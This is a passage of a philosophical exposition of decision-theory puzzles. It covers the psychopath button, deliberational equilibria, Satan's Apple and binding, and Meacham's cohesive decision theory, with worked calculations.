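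In a footnote, Arntzenius assumes that the causal bettor has no idea which bet he will choose. This assumption matters because, if the bettor were sure that he would back the Yankees, he would infer from the announcement "you will lose" that the Red Sox were going to win. Backing the Red Sox would then be worth 2 and backing the Yankees −2, so he would want to switch. Once he was sure that he would switch, he would infer from the same announcement that the Yankees were going to win, and he would want to switch back.

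Arntzenius's other example is the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, where evidentialists and causalists both find box A empty. People who, "insanely" in his word, take only box A even after seeing the contents find 10 dollars there. They foreseeably get richer than everyone else, but he thinks this hardly shows that they are more rational. He offers no separate argument that they are insane. Both updateless decision theory and Meacham's rule recommend taking only box A here, so a supporter of either would deny his premise that doing so is insane.

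### Which bettors face the same choice?

In 2012, the philosophers Arif Ahmed and Huw Price set out the taunt as an argument for evidential decision theory. *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?* (Weatherson 2024) quotes their version. Ahmed replies to the baseball bets in his book *Evidence, Decision and Causality*. According to Schwarz's blog post on the book, *Why ain'cha rich? (EDC, ch.7, part 1)*, Ahmed says that a return is foreseeable in the relevant sense only if the agent can foresee it from the evidence she has when she chooses. When Mary chooses, she already knows whether she will win.

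The reply has some force if one sorts the bets by announcement. Among bettors who hear "you will win", those who back the Red Sox, as evidentialists do, get 2 and those who back the Yankees get 1. Among bettors who hear "you will lose", the Red Sox backers lose 1 and the Yankees backers lose 2. Evidentialists do better by 1 in both groups. They are poorer overall only because they hear "you will lose" nine times in ten, whereas causalists hear it one time in ten. An evidentialist can therefore say what two-boxers say in Newcomb's problem, that the other side had better opportunities.

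Schwarz thinks this reply begs the question, because judging a decision rule by the returns expected at the time of choice, using conditional probabilities, amounts to checking whether it agrees with evidential decision theory. He would rather compare agents for whom everything outside their control is the same. In the baseball case, that means comparing bets on games with the same winner, and in Newcomb's problem, people whose opaque boxes have the same contents. Causalists do better in both cases by this standard. He admits that he can't justify the standard without begging the question either, and he thinks the same is true of every "why ain'cha rich?" argument.

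He illustrates how little an average can prove by imagining a dinner at which the host gives causalists a five-star menu and offers evidentialists a choice between rotten rat meat and stale bread. The causalists eat better, but nobody would take this as evidence for their theory. Weatherson agrees that the averages show little, since for almost any two decision theories there are cases that favour each. He adds his own case, a series of choices over time in which evidentialists predictably do worse than causalists.

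The baseball bets are therefore a good answer to anyone who thinks the taunt is decisive in favour of evidential decision theory, but they are much weaker support for causal decision theory. They are no objection to a theorist who evaluates plans, because before the announcement even the evidential formula assigns 0.70 to "back the Yankees whatever he says" and −0.70 to "back the Red Sox whatever he says".

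### The psychopath button

Arntzenius takes his case against causal decision theory from the philosopher Andy Egan. Johnny can push a button that kills all psychopaths. He would like them dead, but he might be one, and he does not want to die. Not pushing has a utility of 0. Pushing has a utility of 10 if he is not a psychopath and −100 if he is. His credence that he is a psychopath is only 0.01, but he thinks pushing the button would be good evidence that he is. His credence is 0.9 conditional on pushing and 0 conditional on not pushing.

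Pushing would not *make* Johnny a psychopath, so a causal theorist uses Johnny's unconditional credence of 0.01 that he is one. Pushing then has a causal utility of 0.01 × (−100) + 0.99 × 10 = 8.9, and on this view Johnny should push.

Many people find this advice reckless. Arntzenius has no strong intuition about it, and he can see why a causalist would dismiss the evidence as irrelevant, as in Newcomb's problem. He is troubled because Johnny will regret either decision as soon as he makes it. Suppose Johnny has not yet pushed the button but has decided to, and is sure that he will. He must now raise his credence that he is a psychopath to 0.9. Pushing is then worth 0.9 × (−100) + 0.1 × 10 = −89, so he regrets his decision. (The article prints −80, a slip that does not affect the argument.) If he decides not to push, he becomes sure that he is no psychopath, pushing is worth 10, and he regrets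 that decision instead.

In Newcomb's problem a decision also gives the agent evidence about what is in the opaque box, but taking both boxes stays better by the same amount whatever she comes to believe. Johnny's ranking of his options reverses whichever way he decides, and he can foresee this. Arntzenius notes that evidential decision theory does not automatically escape this difficulty. An evidentialist avoids regret if her credences conditional on each act stay fixed while she deliberates, but she can end up in Johnny's position if deliberating changes them.

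### Deliberating to an equilibrium

The remedy is to let Johnny change his mind gradually. He starts with some credence that he will push and some credence that he is a psychopath, and uses them to calculate the causal utilities. Pushing looks better, so he slightly raises his credence that he will push. That is some evidence that he is a psychopath, so he raises his credence in that too and recalculates. He repeats this until his credences give him no reason to change them, a state called *deliberational equilibrium*. Arntzenius calls the resulting view deliberational decision theory.

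In the causal form that Arntzenius favours, the agent compares each act's causal utility at each step with the status quo, which is the average of the acts' causal utilities weighted by her current credences that she will perform them. She may raise her credence only in acts that do better than this average, and she must raise her total credence in those acts. If no act does better, her deliberation is finished.

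For Johnny the arithmetic is short. Let q be his credence that he will push and p his credence that he is a psychopath. If he keeps his conditional credences fixed, p = 0.9q. Not pushing is always worth 0, and pushing is worth

$$CU(\text{push}) = -100p + 10(1-p) = 10 - 110p$$

| Credence that he will push | Credence that he is a psychopath | Causal utility of pushing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 |
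| 1/90 (where he starts) | 0.01 | 8.9 |
| 0.05 | 0.045 | 5.05 |
| 10/99 | 1/11 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.18 | −9.8 |
| 1 | 0.9 | −89 |

If q is below 10/99, he has a reason to raise it, and if q is above 10/99, he has a reason to lower it. So in equilibrium his credence that he will push is 10/99 (about 0.101), and his credence that he is a psychopath is 1/11 (about 0.091).

Arntzenius mistakenly gives credences of 10/110 for pushing and 9/110 for being a psychopath. If Johnny's credence that he is a psychopath is 9/110, pushing has a causal utility of 10 − 9 = 1, which is still better than not pushing, so by Arntzenius's own rule Johnny has to keep raising his credence that he will push. Arntzenius seems to have found the right number, 10/110 (or 1/11), but assigned it to pushing instead of being a psychopath, and then multiplied it by 0.9. Correcting the figures does not affect the theory.

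Such an equilibrium is hard to interpret. Game theorists speak of *mixed decisions*, in which an agent performs various acts with various probabilities. Taken literally, this could mean that Johnny sets the odds on a randomising device and lets it determine his act. Arntzenius objects that people hardly ever have such a device, and that someone who did would face a different problem, with a separate option for every setting of the device. He tentatively identifies a mixed decision with the credences an agent has about her own acts at the end of rational deliberation. On this view, decision theory can be used to assess credences but not to determine which acts are rational. He calls this "odd, to say the least", but accepts it because it deals with cases like Johnny's and connects decision theory with game theory.

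### Whether there is an equilibrium, and which one to be in

To show that an equilibrium always exists, Arntzenius treats the rule for revising credences as a function from one set of credences about acts and situations to another. An equilibrium is a set of credences that the function leaves unchanged. He assumes that there are finitely many acts and situations and that the function is continuous, so small changes in its input make only small changes in its output. The possible sets of credences form a space that is *convex* (it contains the whole line between any two of its points) and *compact* (it is bounded and includes its edges). By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, every continuous function from a finite-dimensional space of this sort to itself leaves at least one point unchanged, so an equilibrium exists.

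With a single number, as in Johnny's case, a graph of his revised credence against his present credence, both running from 0 to 1, shows why. The curve cannot start below the diagonal, since no credence is below 0, or end above it, since no credence is above 1. A curve without jumps must therefore touch the diagonal somewhere, and at that point the revised credence equals the present one.

The proof would fail if there were a discontinuity, for example if a predictor paid only those agents who finished deliberating without being certain what they would do. Arntzenius replies that the laws of nature are very plausibly continuous, and that no physical system governed by continuous laws could respond in this way.

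Arntzenius thinks that an ideally rational person is in equilibrium all along. If she had to deliberate her way there, she would have the wrong credences at every earlier stage. The story about deliberation helps to show that an equilibrium exists. This view also lets him deal with cases that have several equilibria. A person who actually deliberated might get stuck in a poor one because of where she started, but he stipulates that an ideally rational person is in an equilibrium with at least as much utility as any other.

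The theory changes nothing in the original Newcomb problem. Taking both boxes always does better than the status quo until the agent is certain that she will do it, so certainty of taking both is the only equilibrium. The theory does change the choice between the baseball bets if the causal bettor knows how he deliberates. Suppose the perfect predictor tells him that he will win. If he is sure that he will back the Yankees, he is sure that they will win, so that bet is worth 1 and he has no reason to change. If he is sure that he will back the Red Sox, he is sure that they will win, and that bet is worth 2. Both states are equilibria, and the second has the highest utility of any, so under Arntzenius's stipulation he backs the Red Sox, as Mary does. Arntzenius's example of causalists who outdo evidentialists therefore depends on a bettor who does not deliberate as Arntzenius recommends.

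### From deliberation to Nash equilibrium

Arntzenius credits most of this to the philosopher Brian Skyrms and describes the later part of his own article as little more than an exposition of Skyrms's work, especially a 1990 book on the dynamics of deliberation. One result he takes from Skyrms concerns games, in which each player's payoff depends on what all the players do. A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of mixed decisions, one for each player, in which no player can do better by changing only her own.

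He has each player treat the others as she would treat any uncertain part of the world. She starts with credences about everyone's acts, calculates her own utilities, adjusts her credences about her own acts and then adjusts the rest. With no further assumptions, the players may reach credences that do not fit together. Arntzenius therefore adds some:

- All the players start with the same credences about everybody's acts.
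- In those credences, no player's act is evidence about another's.
- Each player knows the rule by which every other player revises credences, and uses that rule to revise her credences about that player.

Under these conditions the deliberational equilibria are exactly the Nash equilibria. If there are several equilibria, the common starting point also determines which one the players approach. Arntzenius concedes that the assumptions are strong and refers to Skyrms for ways to weaken them.

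In the prisoner's dilemma, the result for evidentialists depends on the assumption that the players' acts are not evidence about each other. With the same payoffs as in the game between timeless and causal programs, defecting is better by 1 whatever the other player does. Each player's credence that she will defect therefore rises to certainty, and both get 1. Arntzenius observes that, under this assumption, the result is the same for causalists and evidentialists. The assumption fails for players who regard themselves as near-copies of each other, and such players could cooperate if they were evidentialists.

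### Joyce's defence of foreseen regret

The philosopher James Joyce rejects the underlying maxim. He thinks an agent can rationally do something she knows she will regret. In his view, rationality requires only that she maximise causal expected utility, using credences that reflect all her available evidence about what her acts are likely to cause.

The demand for *all* the evidence already rules out the hasty calculation that gave 8.9. Johnny's own inclination to push is evidence that he is a psychopath, and he can take it into account before he acts. If he does, he deliberates much as Arntzenius describes and reaches the same credences, but he does so to gather evidence about his situation, not to escape regret. When his credence that he is a psychopath is 1/11, both options are worth 0, so either maximises causal expected utility and he may do either. If he then pushes, he will quickly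 come to think that he has probably killed himself. On Joyce's view that is unfortunate but does not make the choice irrational.

Johnny also faces this regret under Arntzenius's equilibrium, once he has acted and knows what he did. If he pushes the button, his credence that he is a psychopath goes to 0.9 and the value of pushing goes to −89, as before. If he doesn't, he will think that he could safely have pushed. The equilibrium is free of regret only in the sense that, while he is still unsure what he will do, he has no reason to become more or less confident that he will push, so it gives him little help in deciding whether to push.

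Joyce's position also weakens the earlier argument against evidentialists. If an agent may sometimes go ahead with a choice she expects to regret, then violating the motto from Piaf's song does not by itself show that evidentialists are wrong. The argument would have to rely entirely on the friend who knows more. A causalist could respond that the two cases differ. Mary's later preference comes from looking at the boxes and would be the same whichever choice she had typed, whereas Johnny's regret comes from his own decision and would be reversed if he had decided the other way.

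### Are mixed decisions worth what Arntzenius thinks?

Plommer (2015), in *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions*, accuses Arntzenius of an arithmetical mistake about the value of mixed decisions. In the paper's example, an animal shelter tosses a fair coin and sends you either two cats or two dogs, brothers named Tom and Tim. You and a friend bet 100 dollars on Tim's species, and a bet on either species is fair. Your friend then proposes that you must bet on "dog" if Tom is a cat and on "cat" if Tom is a dog. Under these terms you are certain to lose 100 dollars, even though each bet considered alone has an expected value of 0. One cannot average the two values, because Tom's species, which decides your bet, is correlated with Tim's.

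One of Plommer's examples shows how this bears on mixed decisions. A host predicts which of two boxes a contestant will open and puts 100 dollars in the other. She gets an extra 10 dollars if she opens box A. If p is her credence that the money is in A, opening A has a causal utility of 100p + 10 and opening B has one of 100(1 − p). The two are equal, at 55 dollars, when p is 9/20. If she trusts the host completely, p is also her credence that she will open B, so in equilibrium she is 55 percent confident of opening A. The average of the two causal utilities is then 55 dollars. But if the host correctly predicts which box she will actually open, she never gets the 100 dollars. She gets 10 dollars when she opens A and nothing when she opens B, an average of 5.50 dollars.

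The same correction applies to Johnny. In equilibrium both of his options have a causal utility of 0, so their average is 0. But he believes that he will push with probability 10/99, and that if he pushes he is probably a psychopath. He should therefore expect an outcome worth 10/99 × (−89), or about −9. A man who was certain that he would leave the button alone would expect 0. That man is not in equilibrium, since pushing would look to him to be worth 10, but he expects a better outcome than Johnny does, so he has reason to question whether he would be better off in equilibrium.

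Plommer grants that mixed decisions solve the problem in some cases, and he finds that his objection applies more to Arntzenius than to David Wallace, who made a similar proposal in 2010. Arntzenius's unusual reading of mixed decisions gives him a partial defence. If an equilibrium is only a state of belief, Johnny never chooses it as he would choose a gamble, and nobody needs to assign it a utility. But Arntzenius does assign utilities to equilibria when he tells ideally rational agents to be in the one with the highest utility, and his rule for revising credences compares each act with an average of causal utilities. Plommer tentatively prefers Joyce's account, in which Johnny's deliberation only has to bring his evidence up to date. Johnny then performs one of the two acts, so nobody has to evaluate a mixture.

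## Satan's Apple and the value of being able to bind oneself

Unlike Johnny, who has a single decision to make, a person who faces a series of decisions can be ruined by the series as a whole even though each choice is the best available when she makes it. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2004), in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, conclude that such a person may have made no mistake and instead lacks *binding*, an option that irrevocably fixes her later acts. Meacham thinks this excuses standard decision theory too easily, and he developed his own rule while arguing against them.

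### An apple in infinitely many pieces

Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve one at a time. If she takes infinitely many, she is expelled from the Garden of Eden. Arntzenius and colleagues say only that she cares most about staying in the Garden and then about eating as much apple as possible. Meacham makes the first piece half the apple, the second a quarter, the third an eighth and so on. He gives each piece a utility equal to its size, and expulsion a utility of −10. The offers come faster and faster and are over within two minutes.

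| Pieces Eve accepts | Utility |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| The first 10 | 0.999 |
| All of them | 1 − 10 = −9 |
| All except the first | 0.5 − 10 = −9.5 |

One more piece never makes a finite number of pieces infinite, so accepting the nth piece leaves Eve better off by 1/2ⁿ whatever she does about the others. If she acts on this reasoning every time, she ends up with −9, although she could have had 0 by refusing every piece or almost 1 by stopping late.

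Arntzenius and colleagues first consider a version in which Eve hands over one complete list of the pieces she wants. Satan's reasoning fails there, because it is reliable only for finite choices. If a woman has a finite wardrobe, some outfit must be the best. If her green trousers also go better than her other trousers with anything else she might wear, the best outfit must include them, since otherwise she could improve it by swapping them in. Eve, however, has no best list. She can improve any finite list by adding a piece, so the fact that she could have improved her list is no objection to it, and she can reasonably settle for a long finite one.

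If Eve decides piece by piece, what she should do depends on how she thinks each choice will affect the later ones. If she is confident that taking the first piece would cause her to take all the others, and that refusing it would cause her to refuse them all, she should refuse it. If she is sure that her present choice has no influence on later ones, she can treat those as fixed, and taking the piece is better. Arntzenius and colleagues accept that in this second case rationality requires Eve to take every piece and lose the Garden.

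To make this easier to accept, they replace Eve with infinitely many advisers in separate cubicles. Each adviser cares only about Eve's interests and decides whether to take one piece. Adviser 37 knows that he cannot influence the others. If he refuses his piece, Eve gets less apple and is no more likely to stay in the Garden, so he should take it. The same reasoning applies to every other adviser, so Eve ends up with every piece and is expelled from the Garden.

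An evidentialist might disagree, because if adviser 37 thinks that the others are like him, his refusing is evidence that they refuse too. Arntzenius and colleagues reject this reasoning because they are causal decision theorists. Meacham wants the case to count against both causal and evidential decision theory, so he stipulates that Eve takes her choices to be evidentially as well as causally independent. Bales, in *Bad Apples and Broken Ladders*, finds that reading contrived, because Eve would naturally treat taking one piece as strong evidence that she will take others.

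### Rational agents who cannot commit themselves

If Eve could bind herself before the first offer, she could commit to taking a million pieces and no more. A resolution would not be enough, because after a million pieces she could reconsider, and she would still do better to take the next piece than to refuse it. Arntzenius and colleagues conclude that certain situations punish rational people "not for their irrationality, but for their inability to self bind". Binding was already known to help people who, like Ulysses approaching the Sirens, expect their values to change for the worse. Eve needs it even though her values stay the same. The verdict that she is rational relies on the common view that a series of choices is rational if every choice in it is.

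The binding has to be extremely reliable. Arntzenius and colleagues credit Jamie Dreier with the observation that even tiny independent chances of a lapse would make it fail. If Eve commits herself to refusing every piece but has a one in ten million chance of accepting each one anyway, she will, with probability 1, accept infinitely many over infinitely many offers. The same lapses would ruin someone who follows a good plan without the power to bind herself.

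Another of their examples needs only two decisions. Two lottery tickets are each worth some power of two in dollars, with no upper limit, and the probabilities are such that whichever ticket's value you know, you expect the other to be worth more. If you learn that ticket A is worth 4 dollars, ticket B is worth 8 with probability 3/7 and 2 with probability 4/7, an average of about 4.57. You can then pay one cent to receive the value of B minus the value of A. Afterwards you forget what A was worth, learn the value of B, and can pay another cent to receive the value of A minus the value of B. Paying looks better each time, but if you pay twice, the two differences cancel and you are certain to lose two cents. Someone who could bind herself would commit to paying neither time. The example still depends on infinity, but through the infinite expected value of each ticket rather than the number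 of choices.

Some people around LessWrong also knew the article. *Trust in Bayes*, a post on Overcoming Bias, the blog from which LessWrong grew, cites it for its summary of a betting puzzle. The citation is not evidence that they took anything from the article about binding.

### The Binding Principle

Meacham generalizes the 2004 conclusion into the *Binding Principle*, according to which a counterintuitive result does not count against a decision theory if it arises only for agents who cannot bind themselves. Arntzenius and colleagues do not state this principle explicitly, but Meacham reports that they confirmed his understanding of their position in correspondence.

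Elga pointed out to Meacham that the principle needs a restriction. Suppose a rule required people to maximise expected utility if they can bind themselves and minimise it if they cannot. Its terrible results would arise only for people who cannot bind themselves, but nobody would want to excuse the rule on those grounds. As one solution, Meacham suggests applying the principle only to rules whose advice depends only on the agent's current credences, current utilities and available acts.

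"Binding" can mean having an extra option, or having the willpower to carry out whatever one plans. Pruss, who discusses Satan's Apple on his blog, uses the word for choosing a strategy and sticking to it no matter what, which is closer to willpower. Meacham argues that Arntzenius and colleagues must mean the extra option, because willpower doesn't help someone who follows standard decision theory. If she plans to act as the theory recommends, willpower doesn't change the outcome, and if she carries out a different plan, she has stopped following the theory.

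Meacham defines the extra options by representing a series of decisions as a tree. Each branching point is a decision problem, which consists of the agent's credences, her utilities and her available acts, and each act is a branch leading away from it. The *binding closure* of a tree adds new acts at every branching point, one for each plan. An agent who chooses one of these acts goes straight to the outcome she would have reached from that point by following the plan. At the start, for instance, Eve can accept or refuse the first piece, and one of her new options is to accept exactly the first hundred pieces, which is worth just under 1. She still has no best option, so Meacham lets her choose any whose expected utility is within a tiny margin of the upper limit. He also allows for acts that fix some of her later choices and leave others open.

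### Losses that the principle would excuse

The principle would help evidentialists in the argument about who gets rich. With transparent boxes, an evidentialist who could bind herself before looking would commit to taking one box, and the predictor would fill it. In the baseball bets, she would commit to betting on the Yankees before hearing the predictor's announcement, and would do as well as a causalist. Only evidentialists who cannot bind themselves lose money in these cases, so under the principle their losses would not count against evidential decision theory.

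A causalist gets no such help if the predictor makes his prediction before she is born, because she cannot bind herself early enough to influence it. This is awkward for Arntzenius, because the principle that he and his co-authors accept would stop him from using the baseball bets, which are his own later reply to the taunt.

A causalist might look for a case where even an evidentialist who can bind herself ends up poor. Suppose her initial credences already reflect what is in both boxes, so she never had a chance to commit herself before knowing the contents. She then takes both and gets only a thousand. Meacham replies that the taunt has no force here, because this evidentialist never expected to gain by taking one box.

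The principle also bears on whether a decision rule recommends itself, a question that Skyrms raised in 1982. A rule is *self-recommending*, given certain credences and utilities, if the plans its followers would carry out are among those it ranks highest. Meacham sets aside cases where a rule's failure to recommend itself would not show a flaw in the rule. For example, an agent may expect to forget how a coin landed before she can bet on it, or to care only about money later in life. An alcoholic may like the idea of going to a bar and not drinking, but doubt that she would manage it. Meacham therefore considers only agents who expect to update properly, keep the same utilities and almost certainly follow the rule.

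Both standard theories still fail the test. An evidentialist takes both transparent boxes, though always taking only one is a far better plan by evidential standards. By causal standards, Eve would do far better to take a hundred pieces than to act as a causalist. If these agents could bind themselves, they would commit to the better plans, and both theories would pass.

The remaining case comes from Gibbard and Harper's *Death in Damascus*. Death will wait for a man tomorrow in the city listed in his appointment book, which was made up weeks ago from highly reliable predictions of where the man will be. The man can go to Damascus or Aleppo, and he dies if Death is waiting there. Whichever city he settles on, he becomes confident that Death is there, so going to the other city has the higher causal expected utility. Meacham does not find this very troubling in itself, since the man goes to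 one city or the other and nothing strange happens.

In a worse variant by Reed Richter, the man stands halfway between the cities, an hour's walk from each, with five hours left before nightfall, when jackals will eat him if he is still in the desert. He is tired and thirsty, and he has to choose a direction at every step. As he walks towards Aleppo, he becomes more confident that he will end up there and that Death is waiting for him, so he turns round. The same thing happens on the way to Damascus. He spends four hours going back and forth, then hurries to the nearer city with an hour left.

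Meacham stipulates that after each step the walker may involuntarily take further steps in random directions, so being nearer to Aleppo makes him likelier to end up there. Without this stipulation, one might object that the walker could foresee turning round, so a step towards Aleppo should not make him any more confident that he will arrive. If he could bind himself, he would pick a city and walk straight to it, so under the principle, his wasted afternoon would not count against causal decision theory.

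Meacham does not discuss counterfactual mugging, but the principle seems to apply there too. On either standard theory, an agent who can bind herself before the toss has reason to commit to paying Omega. On this view, unbound agents' refusal to pay would not be an argument for updateless decision theory.

### Is the lack of an option an excuse?

Meacham rejects the principle by comparing it with a similar defence of causal decision theory. If the man in Death in Damascus could let a coin decide where he goes, his decision would no longer be unstable. A defender might therefore say that instability does not count against the theory, because it arises only for people who cannot randomise.

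Meacham shares Arntzenius's objection that someone who can randomise faces a different decision problem. The coin helps only if Death cannot predict how it lands, in which case the man's chance of surviving rises from almost nothing to 50 percent. His success in this easier problem would not show that causal decision theory handles the original one properly. Similarly, nobody thinks a theory can be excused for giving bad advice to people with limited knowledge because they would do better if they knew everything.

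The same objection applies to binding. To say that she would be all right if she could bind herself is only to say that she would be all right in a different situation. Her ruin in the actual situation is still just as much of a problem.

The two cases differ in a way that strengthens Meacham's point. Tossing the coin gives the man a prospect that neither city offers him, whereas binding acts, by definition, lead only to outcomes the agent could have reached through her ordinary choices. Eve could refuse the hundred-and-first piece. She takes it because causal decision theory favours taking it, so it is hard to put all the blame on her situation.

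Meacham thinks the Binding Principle may seem plausible because people confuse it with a weaker claim based on "ought implies can". The weaker claim is that if no decision rule could avoid a bad result without binding, the result doesn't count against any particular rule. This claim doesn't excuse the standard theories, because other rules avoid the disasters without binding. Meacham offers one such rule, under which an agent performs the acts she would have bound herself to.

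This part of the argument gives only limited support to an alternative rule, because for almost any foreseeable loss that depends on an agent's choices, one can invent a rule that avoids it. "Never take more than a hundred pieces of fruit from Satan" is an example. Causalists know that people who follow a one-boxing rule get rich in the original Newcomb problem, but do not conclude that two-boxing is irrational. The alternative rule has to be credible on other grounds. Meacham accepts that the losses are only some of the relevant considerations, and that standard decision theory may still be the most plausible theory overall.

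Meacham's own rule does not fully protect Eve either. Whichever piece Satan is offering, some excellent plan includes accepting it and stopping later. The rule therefore permits her to accept every time, so she could follow it and still lose the Garden. Meacham acknowledges in a note that his rule only permits her to stop, whereas the rules of Bratman, Gauthier and McClennen can require her to if she has planned to stop at a certain piece. His rule still improves on causal decision theory, which requires her to go on in the "no influence" case.

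### Other defences of the 2004 position

The reasoning about the advisers may be sound even if the Binding Principle is false. Meacham does not discuss that reasoning, and a defender can still say that Eve should take each piece because refusing it would do her no good.

An older dispute with Gauthier supports this. Gauthier argued that since it is in our interests to be trustworthy, it is rational to keep promises even when doing so is worse for us. Parfit (2001) replies that it can be rational to give oneself a disposition and yet irrational to act on it. Similarly, Eve might have every reason to make herself someone who stops after a million pieces, but no reason to stop if she hasn't become such a person. So we can't infer that she ought to stop directly from the fact that she would have bound herself to stop. Meacham can avoid relying on that inference by arguing that his rule gives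 more plausible advice overall.

Hedden (2013), in *Options and Diachronic Tragedy*, argues that a person's options at a given time are only the decisions she can make at that time. A sequence of acts is not an option, so it makes no sense to say that she ought not to have performed it. His example is a young left-wing nobleman who knows he will be right-wing by the age of 60. The young man signs a contract to give 50,000 dollars of his future inheritance to left-wing causes, and the old man gives 50,000 to right-wing causes. At both ages he would prefer giving nothing to making two donations that cancel out. But if he could not control his later self and knew it, each decision was rational. Hedden compares the two stages of his life to two prisoners who both defect. He calls the young man's decision irrational, however, if the young man believes he *can* settle what he will do later and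 fails to do so.

The comparison fits the nobleman better than Eve, whose values never change. Meacham could accept Hedden's account of options, since Meacham's rule also prescribes one act at a time. They would still disagree about whether an agent should judge each act by what she now expects from it or by its place in a plan.

Bales defends causal decision theory even on the assumption that Meacham is right about binding. No series of choices in Satan's Apple is best, because a person who stops after a million pieces could have had a million and one. If passing up a better series were enough to make someone irrational, Eve would be irrational whatever she did. One could reply that only a loss relative to one's starting point matters, but Bales sees no reason to give the starting point special importance. His defence does not obviously help with the man in the desert, because that man has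 a plan he cannot improve on, which is to walk straight to either city.

Philosophers often argue that a pattern of preferences is irrational because a trader could exploit it for a series of payments, an argument known as a *money pump*. Eve can be exploited in the same way, although her preferences have no obvious defect. *Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg*, an article on Satan's Apple and similar puzzles, considers solutions that rely on binding or on the way an agent deliberates, and concludes that if these fail, money-pump arguments are invalid. Meacham could reply that the fault lies in Eve's decision rule, not her preferences. Arntzenius would find the conclusion harder to accept, because the orange juice example he uses to support Desire Reflection is itself a money pump.

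## Meacham's cohesive decision theory

Meacham introduced cohesive decision theory as a counterexample to a claim that a defender of standard decision theory might make, that any rule would ruin Eve if she could not bind herself. He states the rule in about a page, and a long footnote discusses its independent interest and sketches a version for many agents. Under the rule, an agent performs the act assigned by the plan that is best by her initial credences and initial utilities. In effect, she does what she would have bound herself to do at the outset, even if she never had the chance to bind herself.

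### Initial credences, initial utilities

Let CS (for "comprehensive strategy") be the proposition that the agent acts in accordance with a certain plan. Meacham defines the plan's *cohesive expected utility* as

$$CoEU(CS) = \sum_i ic(w_i : CS)\; iu(w_i)$$

Each w is a complete way the world might be, and iu(w) is the utility the agent initially gave it. The term ic(w : CS) is her initial credence in w on the supposition that she follows the plan. As in Meacham's formula for single acts, the colon can be read evidentially or causally, so the rule has an evidential and a causal version.

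In the evidential version, ic(w : CS) is her initial credence in w conditional on CS. In the causal version, Meacham *images* her initial credences on CS. This means taking the credence she gives to each possibility in which she doesn't follow the plan and moving it to the possibility that would have obtained if she had. Lewis's formula gives the same idea in another form:

$$CoEU_{c}(CS) = \sum_i ic(K_i)\; iu(CS \wedge K_i)$$

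Each K is now a hypothesis about how things depend causally on which plan she follows.

Neither version has what Meacham calls the standard form, in which a rule's advice depends only on the agent's current credences, current utilities and available acts. Two people may now agree about everything, want the same things and have the same options, yet have started from different credences and reached agreement through different evidence. The rule can give them different advice. It is also hard to apply for someone who doesn't know what her initial credences were. Meacham therefore offers a second formula:

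$$CoEU_2(CS) = \sum_i cr(ic_i) \sum_j ic_i(w_j : CS)\; u(w_j)$$

Here ic₁, ic₂ and so on are the initial credences she might have had, and cr(icᵢ) is her current credence that she had the i-th of these. She calculates a plan's value under each of them and averages the results, weighting each by cr(icᵢ). Her current utilities u replace her initial ones. The formula now depends only on her present state, so this version does have the standard form.

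Suppose she faces the transparent boxes and can't remember whether she started out thinking that the predictor was 99 percent accurate or that he tossed a coin. By the first set of credences, "always take one" is worth 990,000 and "always take both" is worth 11,000. By the second, they are worth 500,000 and 501,000. If q is her current credence that she started with the first set, "always take one" is worth 979,000q − 1,000(1 − q) more than "always take both", which is positive when q is above about 0.001.

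The change from initial to current utilities can affect what an agent does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) describes a person who plans to save for retirement but, whenever she has a chance to save, prefers one more trivial indulgence. If her initial utilities favoured saving, she saves under the first formula. The second formula ranks plans by what she wants at the moment of temptation, so she spends the money, and does the same next month. The second formula therefore keeps her acts consistent when her beliefs change but not when her desires do.

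### How evidence gets in

Meacham argues that an agent who ranks plans by her initial credences can still respond to what she learns later. A plan assigns an act to each decision problem, and a decision problem includes her current credences and utilities as well as her options. When she learns something, she faces a different decision problem, and the plan may assign a different act to it.

A traveller will hear a weather forecast and then decide whether to carry an umbrella. Her initial credence that the forecast will be for rain is 0.4. Her credence in rain will become 0.6 if it is and 0.1 if it isn't. Carrying the umbrella lowers her utility by 2, and getting wet lowers it by 10.

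| Plan | Expected utility |
|---|---|
| Always carry it | −2 |
| Never carry it | −3 |
| Carry it only if the forecast is for rain | −1.4 |
| Carry it only if the forecast is dry | −3.6 |

The third plan is best, so she carries the umbrella when she hears that it will rain. An agent who updates and compares single acts does the same, because after that forecast carrying the umbrella is worth −2 and going without it is worth −6. The two methods agree because what the traveller does after one forecast does not affect the outcome after the other. They agree in Dai's urn for the same reason.

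### Transparent boxes

With transparent boxes, a follower of the evidential version ranks her plans before taking any evidence into account. Meacham excludes one of the four plans from the game, and the other three are worth 990,000, 11,000 and 1,000. The best plan, worth 990,000, is to take one box whatever she sees. When she looks and finds the million, her credence that it is there rises to 1. She uses this only to identify which of the plan's instructions applies, and that instruction is to take one box. An ordinary evidentialist would use her new credence to compare 1,000,000 with 1,001,000, but the follower of Meacham's rule made her comparison before she looked. If she finds the box empty, she still takes only that box and gets nothing.

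Meacham lists this verdict among the counterintuitive consequences of his rule. The verdict also depends on her initial credences. If she was certain from the beginning that the million was there, the one-box plan is worth 1,000,000 and the two-box plan 1,001,000, so under the rule she should take both boxes. Meacham prefers to interpret initial credences as those she ought to have with no evidence at all, which rules out such certainty but raises other problems.

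### Satan's Apple, where no plan is best

Eve cannot follow the rule as stated, because she has no best plan. The same problem arises for acts. Someone who may name any whole number and receive that many dollars has no best act, so Meacham adds a "good enough" clause to decision theory in general. It covers both the tiny margin he allows Eve and cases without an upper limit, where any option above some very large value is good enough. For cohesive decision theory, the clause has to apply to plans.

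Suppose the margin is one thousandth. The upper limit is 1, so a plan is acceptable if it is worth at least 0.999. Accepting exactly the first ten pieces is acceptable, since it is worth about 0.99902. Refusing any of the first nine pieces lowers a plan's value by at least 1/512, or about 0.002, which exceeds the margin, so every acceptable plan includes all nine. The tenth piece is worth 1/1,024, which is just within the margin. From the tenth piece on, some acceptable plans include the current piece and others leave it out.

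The rule therefore requires Eve to take nine pieces and lets her accept or refuse any piece after that. So she may keep accepting forever, each time citing a different plan that would have had her stop later, and lose the Garden without breaking the rule.

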